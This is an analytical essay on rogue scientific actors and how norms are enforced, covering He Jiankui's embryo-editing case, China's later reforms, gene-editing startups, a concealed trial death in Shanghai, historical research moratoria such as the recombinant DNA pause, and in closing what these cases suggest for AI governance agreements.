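On 30 December 2019, thirteen months after the story broke, a district court in Shenzhen convicted He and two associates of illegal medical practice. The court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). Zhang Renli, of a medical institution in the same province, received two years, and Qin Jinzhou, of another institution, received a suspended sentence of 18 months. Their fines were 1 million and 500,000 yuan, according to Moritsugu's *Chinese scientist linked to gene edited babies sentenced to prison*. All three pleaded guilty. Chinese ministries also barred them for life from working in assisted reproduction and from applying for state research grants.

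The conviction for illegal medical practice depended partly on luck, because the offence applies to people without a doctor's qualification and prosecutors stressed that none of the three had one. They would have had more trouble convicting a licensed fertility doctor for the same acts.

He left prison in April 2022 and soon set up a laboratory in Beijing, where he said he would develop affordable gene therapies for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys muscle. In February 2023 Hong Kong granted him a visa for talented workers, then cancelled it within days. That summer he proposed to edit embryos again, this time to test a mutation that may protect against Alzheimer's disease. He said he would use mouse embryos and human embryos unfit for pregnancy, and would not implant any.

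As far as anyone knows, he has not tried to start another pregnancy. This may be because the lifetime ban keeps him out of Chinese fertility clinics and journalists follow whatever he does, rather than because he fears prison. He does not treat the experiment as a failure. Genetic Literacy Project's *Gene editing embryos* (2025) reports that he told the American broadcaster NPR the twins were healthy but declined to answer more detailed questions. In January 2026 he claimed that all three children were healthy, but *这项研究刚挂出预印本，科学界就吵了起来* (莫, 2026) points out that no independent body has ever assessed them. An ambitious young scientist could conclude from his career that breaking the norm leads to lasting fame after a few years in prison.

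### What China changed

In December 2020 China's legislature made it a crime, from March 2021, to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. The offence covers licensed doctors too. The maximum sentence is three years if the circumstances are serious and seven if they are especially serious. He Jiankui's sentence would fall within the lower range, so the amendment made a conviction more certain without making the usual penalty much harsher. That was probably the right priority, because criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity, although the amendment did not make offenders any easier to catch.

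In 2023 four government departments extended ethics review requirements, which had applied mainly to hospitals, to universities and research institutes. In 2024 the science ministry issued guidelines that again prohibited any clinical use of germline editing.

These reforms dealt mainly with what He had done. They still let hospitals try new genetic treatments on patients after little more than their own review. Health officials drafted a regulation on these treatments in February 2019, but the State Council, China's cabinet, did not publish a final version until October 2025. It took effect on 1 May 2026, more than seven years after the scandal, according to the business reporter 许 (2026) in *半月内两起儿童基因编辑试验死亡事件曝光*. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026) reports that the regulation limits trials to top-tier hospitals and sets stricter manufacturing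 standards and tougher penalties. The Shanghai trial took place while officials were still working on the regulation.

### A Russian scientist who asked first

Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist at a state fertility centre in Moscow, announced in June 2019 that he wanted to edit CCR5 in embryos. He first planned to implant the embryos in women with HIV, then turned to an inherited form of deafness and found five interested couples. Both partners in each couple were deaf, and any child they had together would be deaf too, so screening embryos would not have helped.

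The worldwide condemnation of He Jiankui had not deterred Rebrikov, although no court had yet sentenced anyone. Rebrikov stopped because the health ministry would not approve the work, and he had said he would not go ahead without approval, so he was not a rogue actor. Official review worked in his case, but he had submitted to it voluntarily, unlike He Jiankui.

### Companies that want to edit embryos

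Six years later, private companies began to say openly that they hoped to produce gene-edited babies. In August 2025, NPR (2025) described a venture founded by the entrepreneur Cathy Tie as the first to announce such plans. Tie called it the Manhattan Project, later Manhattan Genomics, and promised to work "in the light, with transparency". Cross (2026), in *Embryo editing entrepreneur Cathy Tie closes one startup and begins another*, writes that in 2025 Tie announced an apparent marriage to He Jiankui and then a break-up.

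Undark (2026) names two more American startups with similar ambitions, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive. Bootstrap closed in late 2025 because it could not raise more money, and Manhattan dissolved after its founders quarrelled over where it should operate. Neither had announced a scientific breakthrough, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI奥尔特曼参投，“设计婴儿”是一门怎样的生意？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Preventive is still running, and in 2025 it raised nearly $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

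Tie started another company, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. In its launch statement, Origin Genomics promised to work only in the United States, under an independent ethics board. By September it was testing its method on cells (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Preventive says it will find out whether editing can be safe before selling it, and will not lower its standards to save time. Nucleus Genomics already sells embryo screening for $9,999 through more than 165 clinics. It pays for embryo-editing research at Columbia University and hopes to offer editing to its customers eventually.

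These commitments go further than anything He Jiankui offered, but they are voluntary, and a company short of money could drop them. They also allow the work to move abroad. Chase Denecke, who founded Bootstrap, said the first customers would probably be people who travel to countries with loose rules on IVF. In that case, the most permissive country would decide for everyone, as the unilateralist's curse predicts.

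In 2025 two scientific societies and an industry group in cell and gene therapy proposed a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Its fixed length makes it harder to mistake for a checklist than the conditions the National Academies set in 2017. But the moratorium is not binding, and a privately funded company does not need the societies' approval. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks most such companies simply want to make "improved" babies. He told the Financial Times, with regret, that nobody could stop them.

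The law may restrain these companies more by discouraging investors than by frightening scientists. Eriona Hysolli, Manhattan's other founder, said that regulatory uncertainty could put investors off, and one venture firm said it was staying away for ethical reasons. Denecke blamed Bootstrap's closure partly on the small number of investors who understand the technology, so it cannot be attributed to the law alone. A few wealthy backers can be enough to fund such a company, as Preventive's $30 million shows.

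### The embryo experiments of June 2026

The companies still lack a technique that works reliably. In 2020 the geneticist Dieter Egli and his colleagues at Columbia tried to use CRISPR to repair a gene for inherited blindness in human embryos. The repair failed in about half of them. Some lost long stretches of DNA, and others had damage to the whole chromosome.

On 1 June 2026 Egli's team posted results from base editing, a gentler method that changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. 中国科学报's *人类胚胎首次实现精准基因编辑，批评者担心引发商业化热潮* (2026) reports that the researchers switched off PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and altered two genes involved in making fetal haemoglobin, copying a natural mutation that eases sickle cell disease. They saw none of the widespread damage that CRISPR had caused.

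But the edits reached only some of the cells in an embryo. The researchers delivered the editor as messenger RNA, and too much of it stopped the cells from dividing. Egli said the method was far from ready for patients and that he firmly opposed using it to enhance children.

Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, worried that rich people might try it anyway. He thought a laboratory for IVF and genetic testing might cost only a few million dollars, and that reckless attempts could produce sick children. Egli replied that careful research helps prevent misuse by exposing the dangers. That may be true of people who heed the results, but He Jiankui went ahead even though his own data showed serious problems. One of the paper's authors works for Nucleus, so at least one company with commercial plans will understand the results well.

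On 25 June, Kathy Niakan's group at the University of Cambridge reported base editing of human embryos for a different purpose. The group switched off a gene called NANOG to learn what it does in early development (王, 2026, *人类胚胎又进行基因编辑，这次为揭示发育秘密*). The edited embryos could not properly form the cells that become the body, and the researchers kept them for only about a week. Neither team broke the norm, which has allowed laboratory research since 2015, but the work of both may make it easier for someone else to break it.

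### The death of a girl in Shanghai

In July 2023 a couple in Shanghai contacted Zilong Qiu, a well-known neuroscientist at the Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine. Their daughter had Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome, a rare condition that slows development. In her case a single DNA letter was wrong, and Qiu worked on base editors that might correct it. *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy) reports that her symptoms were milder than those of many patients. If treated, she would be the first person to receive a gene-editing therapy aimed at the brain.

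The state broadcaster 央视新闻 published the full findings of the Shanghai government's later investigation in *上海公布“交大医学院基因编辑研究事件”调查结果* (2026). Xinhua Hospital's ethics committee had noticed that evidence on toxicity and safety was missing and asked for more, but it approved the trial on 2 January 2025 without receiving any. The committee therefore knew about the main problem when it approved the trial, whereas He Jiankui's reviewers may never have seen his application.

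A safety study in monkeys, finished that February, contained warning signs, but Qiu's team did not pass the results to the doctor in charge of the trial in time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *An investigation alleges that the death of a girl in China*, Gemma Marfany, a geneticist at the University of Barcelona, said the four monkeys had suffered severe liver and kidney damage. The consent form the parents signed on 20 February mentioned serious complications but, the investigators found, did not emphasise the risk of death. The parents say nobody warned them that their daughter could die. Qiu had assured them there would be "no safety catastrophes", according to recordings the family made.

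On 24 March doctors infused trillions of viruses carrying the base editor into the girl's spinal fluid. She died seven days later, at age six. On 2 April the ethics committee concluded that the therapy had caused thrombotic microangiopathy, in which clots block small blood vessels, and ended the study.

The family had paid for much of the work. Borrell's *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy* puts the sum at $860,000, from savings and relatives. The official findings list 5.34 million yuan in donations, most of it for making the virus and testing it on animals. They also list about 1.06 million yuan in gifts to team members, who therefore had a reason to keep a doubtful project going. A researcher named Yang took 900,000 yuan and expensive liquor, and Qiu took liquor and electronics worth about 100,000 yuan.

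Qiu's team sent a paper on the animal research to *Nature* in December 2024, before the girl's treatment. The researchers revised it several times, and *Nature* published it on 18 February 2026, almost eleven months after she died. The paper left out her death, her family's money and the monkey safety report. *Nature*'s deputy editor, Victoria Aranda, told Retraction Watch that the team had never informed the journal of any human trial. The trial was listed in a public American registry, but nobody updated the entry for more than a year, so it did not show that the only patient had died.

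In September 2025, before the public knew about the case, a district health department fined the hospital about $3,600 for poor oversight and for failing to register the study as commercially sponsored. According to the family, the hospital gave the lead doctor a verbal reprimand. When the parents came across the *Nature* paper, they asked the university to investigate and to have the paper withdrawn. The university refused, and the parents told their story to Borrell. *Science* and Retraction Watch published it in late July 2026, almost 16 months after the girl's death. *Nature* added a warning to the paper on 29 July.

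The Shanghai government announced much heavier penalties on 13 November.

| Person | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Qiu, who led the laboratory research | Dismissal and a five-year ban from government research projects |
| Yang, first author of the paper | Dismissal and a five-year ban from government research projects |
| Yu, the doctor in charge of the trial | Loss of his post as head of research, demotion by two grades and a five-year ban |
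| Head of the ethics committee's office | Loss of that post and of Communist Party positions, demotion by one grade |
| Former head of the hospital's clinical research centre | Loss of party positions, demotion by one grade |
| Former chair of the ethics committee | Serious party warning |
| Two members of Qiu's team | Administrative warnings |

The investigators found no fabricated data, but the paper had misdescribed some of its methods. The announcement mentioned no criminal charges. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026) notes that Qiu had faced no public sanction before journalists exposed the death.

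### A lawful trial with weak oversight

Qiu edited a patient's body cells, so nobody could inherit the change, and Chinese rules allowed such trials. A company normally needs the national regulator's approval before testing a new drug on people, but doctors at major hospitals could also run investigator-initiated trials, which needed only local review. According to an analysis McCarthy cites, more than 30,000 people have joined over a thousand such trials of cell and gene therapies since 2015, about twice as many people as have joined the nationally supervised ones.

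Other countries have similar arrangements for good reason. Companies have little to gain from a drug for a handful of patients, and a sick child can die before a drug gets full approval. In early 2025 doctors in Philadelphia began treating a baby with a custom-made base editor for a life-threatening metabolic disease, and he survived. The girl in Shanghai was in no comparable danger, and the ethics committee was responsible for weighing that difference.

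Qiu and his colleagues did break other norms by taking money from a patient's family and leaving a death out of the published record. This was concealment under weak oversight, which stricter embryo laws would not have affected. Joy Zhang, a sociologist at the University of Kent, finds the case "much more worrying" than the He affair because these were established scientists at one of China's most prestigious universities. Unlike He Jiankui, who had to get around the system, the Shanghai team had its approval.

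The penalties also gave other researchers little reason to be honest. When only the hospital and local officials were involved, the known penalties for the death were a reprimand and a $3,600 fine, which was less than half of one per cent of what the family had paid. The dismissals came after the press coverage. A researcher in the same position might reasonably fear journalists much more than regulators, and decide that keeping quiet is the safest way to avoid coverage.

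### A second death

Another gene-editing death soon came to light. On 5 August 2026 the Shanghai company HuidaGene Therapeutics confirmed that a participant in its trial for Duchenne muscular dystrophy had died in August 2025. The Straits Times' *Child dies in Chinese gene-editing trial* (2026) identifies the patient as a child. In its statement, quoted by 许, the company said the participant had received a high dose of the virus that carries the therapy, suffered a severe immune reaction and died of acute respiratory failure. It said the other three participants had no similar reaction. SCGE's *An Open-label, Multidose Dose-escalation Study*, a copy of the trial's registry record, also lists four participants but no results.

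HuidaGene said it had submitted its findings for peer review in January 2026, so it may have intended to publish them. But its former chief executive, Lu Yingming, said he had left after failing to persuade the company to disclose the accident fully. He also acknowledged that doses as high as the company's were known to be dangerous. This too was an investigator-initiated trial of a permitted kind of treatment. The Straits Times mentions a third death, in a trial of a therapy from RiboX Therapeutics, and two US lawmakers have cited all three deaths in urging closer scrutiny of Chinese trial data.

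The May 2026 regulation brings such trials under national supervision and requires hospitals to report adverse reactions. Calvin Ho, a law professor at Monash University, said it would be speculation to claim that the rules would have saved the girl, but he hoped they would have made the hospital more careful. Reporting to the authorities alone would not have been enough, since local officials fined the hospital but did not inform the public. The new system will help more if national officials publicly disclose the deaths they learn about.

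### Why there have been no more known births

According to McCarthy, He Jiankui was still the only researcher known to have edited embryos for implantation as of July 2026. This alone is weak evidence that his punishment worked. Scientists adapted CRISPR for gene editing in 2012, and over the next six years one researcher is known to have used it to create gene-edited babies. At that rate, the following eight years would have produced 1.3 cases on average, with about a 26% chance of none. The rate is also very uncertain because it is based on a single case.

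There is a little direct evidence of fear. An American reporter, in an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, describes scientists who privately favour embryo editing but are mostly too timid to say so, and supposes that they are thinking of He's imprisonment. This is one journalist's impression, and it concerns what scientists say more than what they do. Fear could also explain the new companies' promises to stay within the law, but it is hard to tell whether they fear prison, want to reassure investors or simply agree with the rules.

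Technical difficulty probably explains a good deal. Any competent team that read Egli's 2020 results would have known that CRISPR could badly damage an embryo. Such damage also makes an embryo less likely to develop, so some attempts could fail undetected because no child was born. But difficulty is a poor safeguard against someone who misreads the data or doesn't care, and base editing has already made the work less difficult.

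Demand has also been low. Urnov argues that couples at risk of passing on a disease can already have their embryos screened, which makes editing pointless for nearly all of them. Exceptions such as Rebrikov's deaf couples are rare. Enhancement could attract many more customers, and some supporters of the companies hope to influence traits like intelligence. Lovell-Badge calls such plans very unreliable, but that may not deter customers, since people already pay Nucleus for predictions of their embryos' IQ.

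Somebody may also have tried in secret. He Jiankui was discovered because he sought publication, but a private clinic with paying clients would not need to publish. In Shanghai, a hospital, its ethics committee and a district health department all dealt with the case, yet the public heard nothing for 16 months. The girl's parents spoke out because they were angry and had nothing left to protect. The parents of a healthy edited child would have good reason to stay quiet. A program with many births would be harder to hide because staff, clients and suppliers would all have to keep silent, but one or two births could easily go unnoticed.

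Technical difficulty and low demand probably explain most of the gap, and the law has a smaller effect. The threat of punishment should work best on people who need a licensed clinic, a reputable journal or cautious investors. It does much less to deter a rich client and a willing doctor in a country with no law against the procedure, and they will have more reason to try as base editing improves.

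## What a few known cases can and cannot show

If other children have been edited and only their families know, the known offenders may be a poor guide to the undiscovered ones. The table compares the main known cases in gene editing, biological weapons and geoengineering.

| Case | Start | Detection lag | Who exposed it | Exposure and harm | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet weapons program | End of 1971 | Almost 18 years | A defector | After the Sverdlovsk deaths | None |
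| Sverdlovsk leak | April 1979 | 9 months | An anonymous writer in an émigré magazine | After at least 66 deaths | None for the military |
| Iron release off Haida Gwaii | July 2012 | 3 months | A newspaper | After the release, harm unproved | None known |
| He Jiankui's trial | June 2016 (team) or March 2017 (ethics application) | 29 or 21 months | A reporter who found He's own registry entry | After two births, before the third | Three years in prison and a fine |
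| Balloons in Mexico | April 2022 | 8 months | A reporter | After the release, harm very unlikely | Announcement of a ban, no known fine |
| Balloon in England | September 2022 | 6 months | A reporter | After the release, harm very unlikely | None known |
| Concealed death in Shanghai | March 2025 | 16 months | The girl's parents, through reporters | After the death | Dismissals and research bans |

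In the cases in the table, exposure never came early enough to prevent the act, and it never came from an ethics committee or inspector. But the table lists only violations, so it leaves out the successes of official oversight and cannot show that oversight never works. Denis Rebrikov, for example, is not listed because no violation followed when Russia's health ministry refused to approve his plan to edit embryos.

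### Violations that nobody has found

Researchers can study only exposed violations. If k violations are known, and each violation has a probability d of coming to light, a simple estimate of the true total is k/d. Three known cases imply a total of about 3.3 if 90% of violations come to light, but 10 if only 30% do, which would leave seven hidden.

Even someone who knew the detection rate could not be sure of the total number of cases. If each case had a 30% chance of being detected, a total of five would produce three or more known cases 16% of the time, and a total of 20 would produce three or fewer 11% of the time.

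Nobody knows the rate or can work it out from the known cases. Closed archives and sites that later open are a better source. By the 1980s, US analysts had identified at least seven Soviet military facilities working on biological weapons, but the program turned out to have 40 to 50 sites. This gives some idea of how much outsiders can miss, though it comes from one unusually well-guarded program.

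Some offenders are also easier to find than others. Suppose ten scientists break a norm to become famous and ten do it quietly for paying clients. If 90% of the fame-seekers and 10% of the others are discovered, the public will know of nine fame-seekers and one quiet offender. Anyone studying those ten would think rogue scientists nearly always want fame, when only half do. He Jiankui wanted to publish and Make Sunsets wanted customers, so both were the type outsiders are likely to find.

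At least one source hints at an earlier case in human reproduction. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper Cook-Deegan wrote for a US bioethics commission in 1997, mentions reliable information about a pregnancy already under way, though Cook-Deegan had no direct information and did not know which country it was in. The doctors had apparently used another woman's egg to try to prevent an inherited disease of the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. A daughter could pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to her own children. The method replaced DNA without editing it, so whether it broke the norm against germline changes depended on the wording of each country's rules. Any count of violations therefore depends on how the rules define them as well as on which cases are detected.

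### Why known detection lags mislead

The lags in the table are a biased sample too, because a lag can be measured only after somebody exposes the violation. Suppose one violation begins every year, and exposing them takes one year and 15 years alternately. After ten years, outsiders will know only about violations that took one year to expose, so they will calculate an average lag of one year when the true average is eight.

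This matters most for new technologies. If someone had begun a secret CRISPR program in 2012 and hidden it for as long as the Soviet Union hid its weapons program, it would not come to light until about 2030.

A bias also runs in the other direction, because a long program gives outsiders more chances to notice it. If a secret activity has a 5% chance of exposure each year, an 18-year program has a 60% chance of being exposed, compared with 5% for a one-year project. Short projects that leave little evidence may therefore never be discovered, which would leave them out of the average.

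The seven lags range from three months to almost 18 years, and no average of them would be a reliable forecast.

### The recombinant DNA pause

Violations need to be compared with cases in which scientists held back. In the best-known case, in 1971, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning an experiment with DNA from a monkey virus. His student Janet Mertz described it during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Robert Pollack, who was teaching there, phoned Berg to object. Berg gave up the experiment because he could not be certain that it was safe for himself and his staff, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. He Jiankui also heard objections from colleagues, but his experiment endangered other people rather than himself.

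By 1973 other researchers had combined DNA from different sources and made it work in bacteria. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. Some researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, but no one is known to have broken the pause.

The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, including 16 reporters, met at Asilomar in California. Despite opposition from a minority, they decided that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments with higher estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as the dangers proved smaller than scientists had feared.

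Leading laboratories already had the technique, and whoever used it first could expect fame and patents, so neither difficulty nor lack of reward can explain this restraint. The norm seems to have been the main reason for it, but conditions were very favourable. The pause was short and had a clear purpose, and the researchers were protecting themselves as well as the public. They also depended heavily on NIH, which funded the vast majority of the research, and many feared that Congress would impose something worse.

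Scientists obeyed the pause more fully than the NIH guidelines that replaced it. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat gene for insulin using carrier DNA that NIH's advisers had approved but its director had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan says this began as an honest misunderstanding. But Ullrich learned of the problem on 4 February, almost four weeks before he confirmed that the cloning had worked. He destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and repeated the experiment with certified material. His superiors announced the achievement in May without mentioning the breach, which a reporter for *Science* revealed on 30 September.

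NIH and the university investigated and took no further action. Years later a patent lawsuit forced the release of more documents, and in 1995 the judge cast doubt on the investigations' findings. Without a dispute over a valuable patent, those documents might never have become public.

In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately broke American rules on recombinant DNA and research on people. He put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. Cline had to resign as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to his applications for NIH money. Cook-Deegan considers this a fitting punishment if Cline acted to improve his reputation, since his reputation suffered most.

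Cook-Deegan also thinks that heavier or scientifically doubtful rules would have led to more breaches. Researchers accepted a short delay while the danger seemed real, but they probably would not have tolerated a permanent delay after the danger began to look imaginary.

### Human cloning and mirror bacteria

In February 1997 a Scottish team announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) describes how quickly restraint followed. Within ten days President Clinton had barred federal money for cloning people and asked private laboratories to hold off. The biotechnology industry's association agreed at once, and several scientific societies adopted five-year moratoria. In 1998 one scientist announced that he would clone people before Congress could ban it, and the US Food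 and Drug Administration responded that any attempt without its approval would be illegal. Congress never passed a ban, and attempts to agree an international convention failed, although some countries and American states passed laws of their own.

Almost thirty years later, there is still no confirmed birth of a cloned human. This is much weaker evidence for the power of norms than the recombinant DNA pause. Cloning people looked dangerous from the start because there were signs that clones might be deformed or age early. It also offered very little that anyone needed. Cook-Deegan could think of no compelling reason to do it and suggested that a moratorium's main purpose might be to stop "an egocentric billionaire". Difficulty and lack of demand are probably the main reasons no birth has been confirmed, and few people seriously tested the norm.

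Herzog and Parson credit the voluntary moratoria with calming the public and heading off badly drafted laws. They also point out that a moratorium's scope is hard to define, because a broad rule can stop valuable research and a narrow one becomes obsolete when scientists find a different technique.

Mirror bacteria are a more recent case. Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might largely fail to respond to it, and it might have few natural enemies. In December 2024 nearly 40 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to work towards such organisms and supported the call with a report of almost 300 pages, according to ZME Science. Some of them, including Kate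 Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had already stopped their own work in this area, ITC.ua reports.

The norm has spread since then, but mostly as advice. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes a statement from a 2025 conference on the legacy of Asilomar that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse. The biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady said he was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed.

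Nobody is known to have made a mirror bacterium, but nobody yet can. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that the first was probably at least ten years away, though money and determination might bring it closer. It also saw few potential benefits. The norm will not face a real test until the work becomes feasible.

That test may be hard to recognise. A scientific brief published by United Nations University rates the risk from individual mirror molecules as low, and they may be useful in medicine. But WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns that some enabling technologies could be important steps towards a whole organism, and says that scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria. A laboratory could make considerable progress towards them without doing anything that its field has clearly agreed to avoid. The lack of benefit also wouldn't deter someone who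 wants to do harm.

### The first IVF baby

Critics of Bostrom and colleagues object that deference can block good acts as well as bad ones, and IVF is a natural example. In 1969 the Cambridge physiologist Robert Edwards reported fertilising human eggs in a laboratory. His partner was Patrick Steptoe, a gynaecologist in Oldham, in northern England.

Some critics said that scientists were playing God, a complaint that *Use of in vitro fertilization* traces to reports of animal experiments in the 1930s. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* recounts that in 1971 the American scientist Leon Kass listed laboratory fertilisation among the technologies that risked "dehumanization".

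Fellow scientists and doctors had more practical objections. *Robert Edwards* (Johnson, 2011) explains that they worried about overpopulation and hardly thought of infertility as a medical problem. They therefore saw IVF as an experiment on people, not a treatment, and judged its risks by that standard.

In 1971 Edwards and Steptoe asked the Medical Research Council, then Britain's main funder of medical research, for long-term support, but the council refused. *Why the Medical Research Council refused Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe support* (2010), a study of the council's archives, found that reviewers feared fatal abnormalities, wanted tests on other primates first, and disliked the publicity around the project. The council had earlier invited the two men to work at its new research centre, but they preferred a grant at Cambridge, so both ethics and institutional arrangements contributed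 to the refusal.

Edwards and Steptoe carried on with private money. For seven years Edwards and his colleague Jean Purdy travelled between Cambridge and Oldham, a 12-hour round trip. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in 1978. After just two healthy births, the council became an enthusiastic supporter.

*A 14-day limit for bioethics* describes how public attitudes to IVF became more critical after the initial excitement, leading to demands for oversight and to Britain's 14-day limit on growing embryos for research. Parliament approved the work only after a battle of some 11 years. By 2018, more than 8 million people had been born through IVF, according to *Revisiting selected ethical aspects of current clinical in vitro fertilization (IVF) practice*.

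This success does not show that the council was unreasonable in 1971. Two healthy babies were very weak evidence of safety. If IVF had caused serious abnormalities in one birth in five, both babies would still have been healthy 64% of the time. He Jiankui's claim that all three edited children are healthy would also be weak evidence, even if independent doctors confirmed it, because at that level of risk all three would be healthy about half the time. IVF is also famous because it worked, and people may have forgotten many acts of defiance that achieved nothing.

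Edwards and Steptoe were not really rogue actors either. The council declined to fund their work but did not forbid it, and scientists had not agreed to refrain from it. They published their results and argued for IVF in public, so critics could object before any child was born. Existing medicine also often could not help infertile couples. He Jiankui, by contrast, hid a trial that his field had agreed nobody should run, and the sperm washing had already met the only immediate medical need. IVF is therefore a good argument for letting scientists openly defy received opinion, but not for letting them break rules in secret.

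Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2018), in *Moratoria and Innovation in the Reproductive Sciences*, argue that governments have often overreacted to new biology with hasty bans. American policy on IVF gives their argument some support. The federal government refused for years to fund IVF research, and private clinics went ahead using patients' money. Cook-Deegan quotes a 1988 congressional study's conclusion that this refusal had deprived the government of its most direct means of preventing unacceptable practices.

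### When taboos and moratoria hold

Herzog and Parson compared twelve moratoria, on activities ranging from whaling to nuclear tests, and found earlier research on the subject "strikingly thin". They argue that a moratorium needs to suit its purpose. If the purpose is to assess a danger, it should stop the risky work without stopping the research needed to understand the risk, and it should end only when outsiders can trust the new safeguards. If opponents think an activity is wrong in itself, no safety study will satisfy them. Herzog and Parson expect people in the field never to support a moratorium on those grounds, so a government has to impose it.

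Scientists who keep to a voluntary pause may still fail to persuade outsiders that they can regulate themselves, as influenza researchers found. In January 2012, after an outcry over experiments that had altered a bird flu virus, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause. They extended it and resumed work about a year later, but critics complained that they had spent the time justifying themselves instead of listening. In October 2014, after safety lapses at government laboratories, the US government suspended funding for such experiments and asked privately funded researchers to stop as well.

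AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It concludes that norms work best alongside enforceable rules. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission might lose its standing in medicine as well as its licence. Scientists have the most influence while a field is young and small, but taboos in such a field are also fragile. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years.

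AI Impacts also gives a good reason to doubt its own examples. A technology may be worth billions to society but not much to anyone able to build it, so a company that held back may have felt little temptation. The same doubt applies to human cloning, and even more to mirror bacteria.

Successful restraint is also easy to overlook. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas notes that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they undertook or considered. People forget weapons that nobody built, or assume they were never practical, which makes norms look weaker than they are. Hidden violations have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which error is larger. Maas also found that governments held back for mixed reasons, including cost and bureaucratic infighting, so not every abandoned program is a success for a norm.

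### Which claims the evidence can support

A single well-documented case can disprove a general rule, even if many other cases remain hidden. The Soviet program shows that signing a treaty does not ensure that a state will keep it. He Jiankui's gene-editing trial shows that experts who recognise a violation may still not report it. The recombinant DNA pause shows that scientists will sometimes give up valuable work voluntarily, at least for a few months.

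The order of events within a case can also test an explanation. For example, the dates of He Jiankui's embryo-editing trial count against the idea that the National Academies' 2017 criteria inspired it, and they would still do so if more secret trials were discovered.

The cases cannot show how often norms fail. Even if half of all such norms failed, three chosen at random would all hold one time in eight, and the three examples of restraint here are famous, not randomly chosen.

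The known cases also cannot show which barrier matters most, because they differ in too many ways. He Jiankui and Rebrikov are the closest pair, but they worked in different countries, at different times, and had different attitudes to official review. Any of these differences could explain why only one of them went ahead.

Claims about deterrence are even harder to support. To test them, researchers would need to know how many people seriously considered breaking a norm and decided against it, and why, but most of those people have no reason to tell anyone.

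## How far the cases carry over to AI developers

Writers on AI policy often draw on these fields, especially arms control, though a few cases can prove little. They want to know whether one company or government could build a dangerously capable system while others held back, and what might stop it.

### Who has made the comparison

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses the Biological Weapons Convention as a case study because military AI raises similar verification problems. It warns that agreements without credible verification may bring little security. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, also note that the convention lacks formal verification.

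Other writers prefer treaties with inspectors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has cited agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model for a pause, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the company really wanted to slow down.

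The most hopeful conclusion comes from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2023 argument by Baker that checking compliance with AI agreements could become no harder than the nuclear checks that succeeded. Governments would have to prepare and focus on things they can count, such as chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a more cautious study by Vermeer, who compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer found that none fits AI perfectly and that the most useful comparison depends on which risks arise.

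### No shared rule against more capable systems

A rogue actor has to break an agreement, and AI developers have not agreed to stop making their systems more capable. A company that trains the strongest model yet is doing what its investors, and often its government, want. Almost everyone in He Jiankui's field agreed that nobody should implant an edited embryo yet, but in AI, even people who worry about catastrophe disagree over whether development should stop. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he wants to slow down. Lifland, who works at a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate a slowdown with China.

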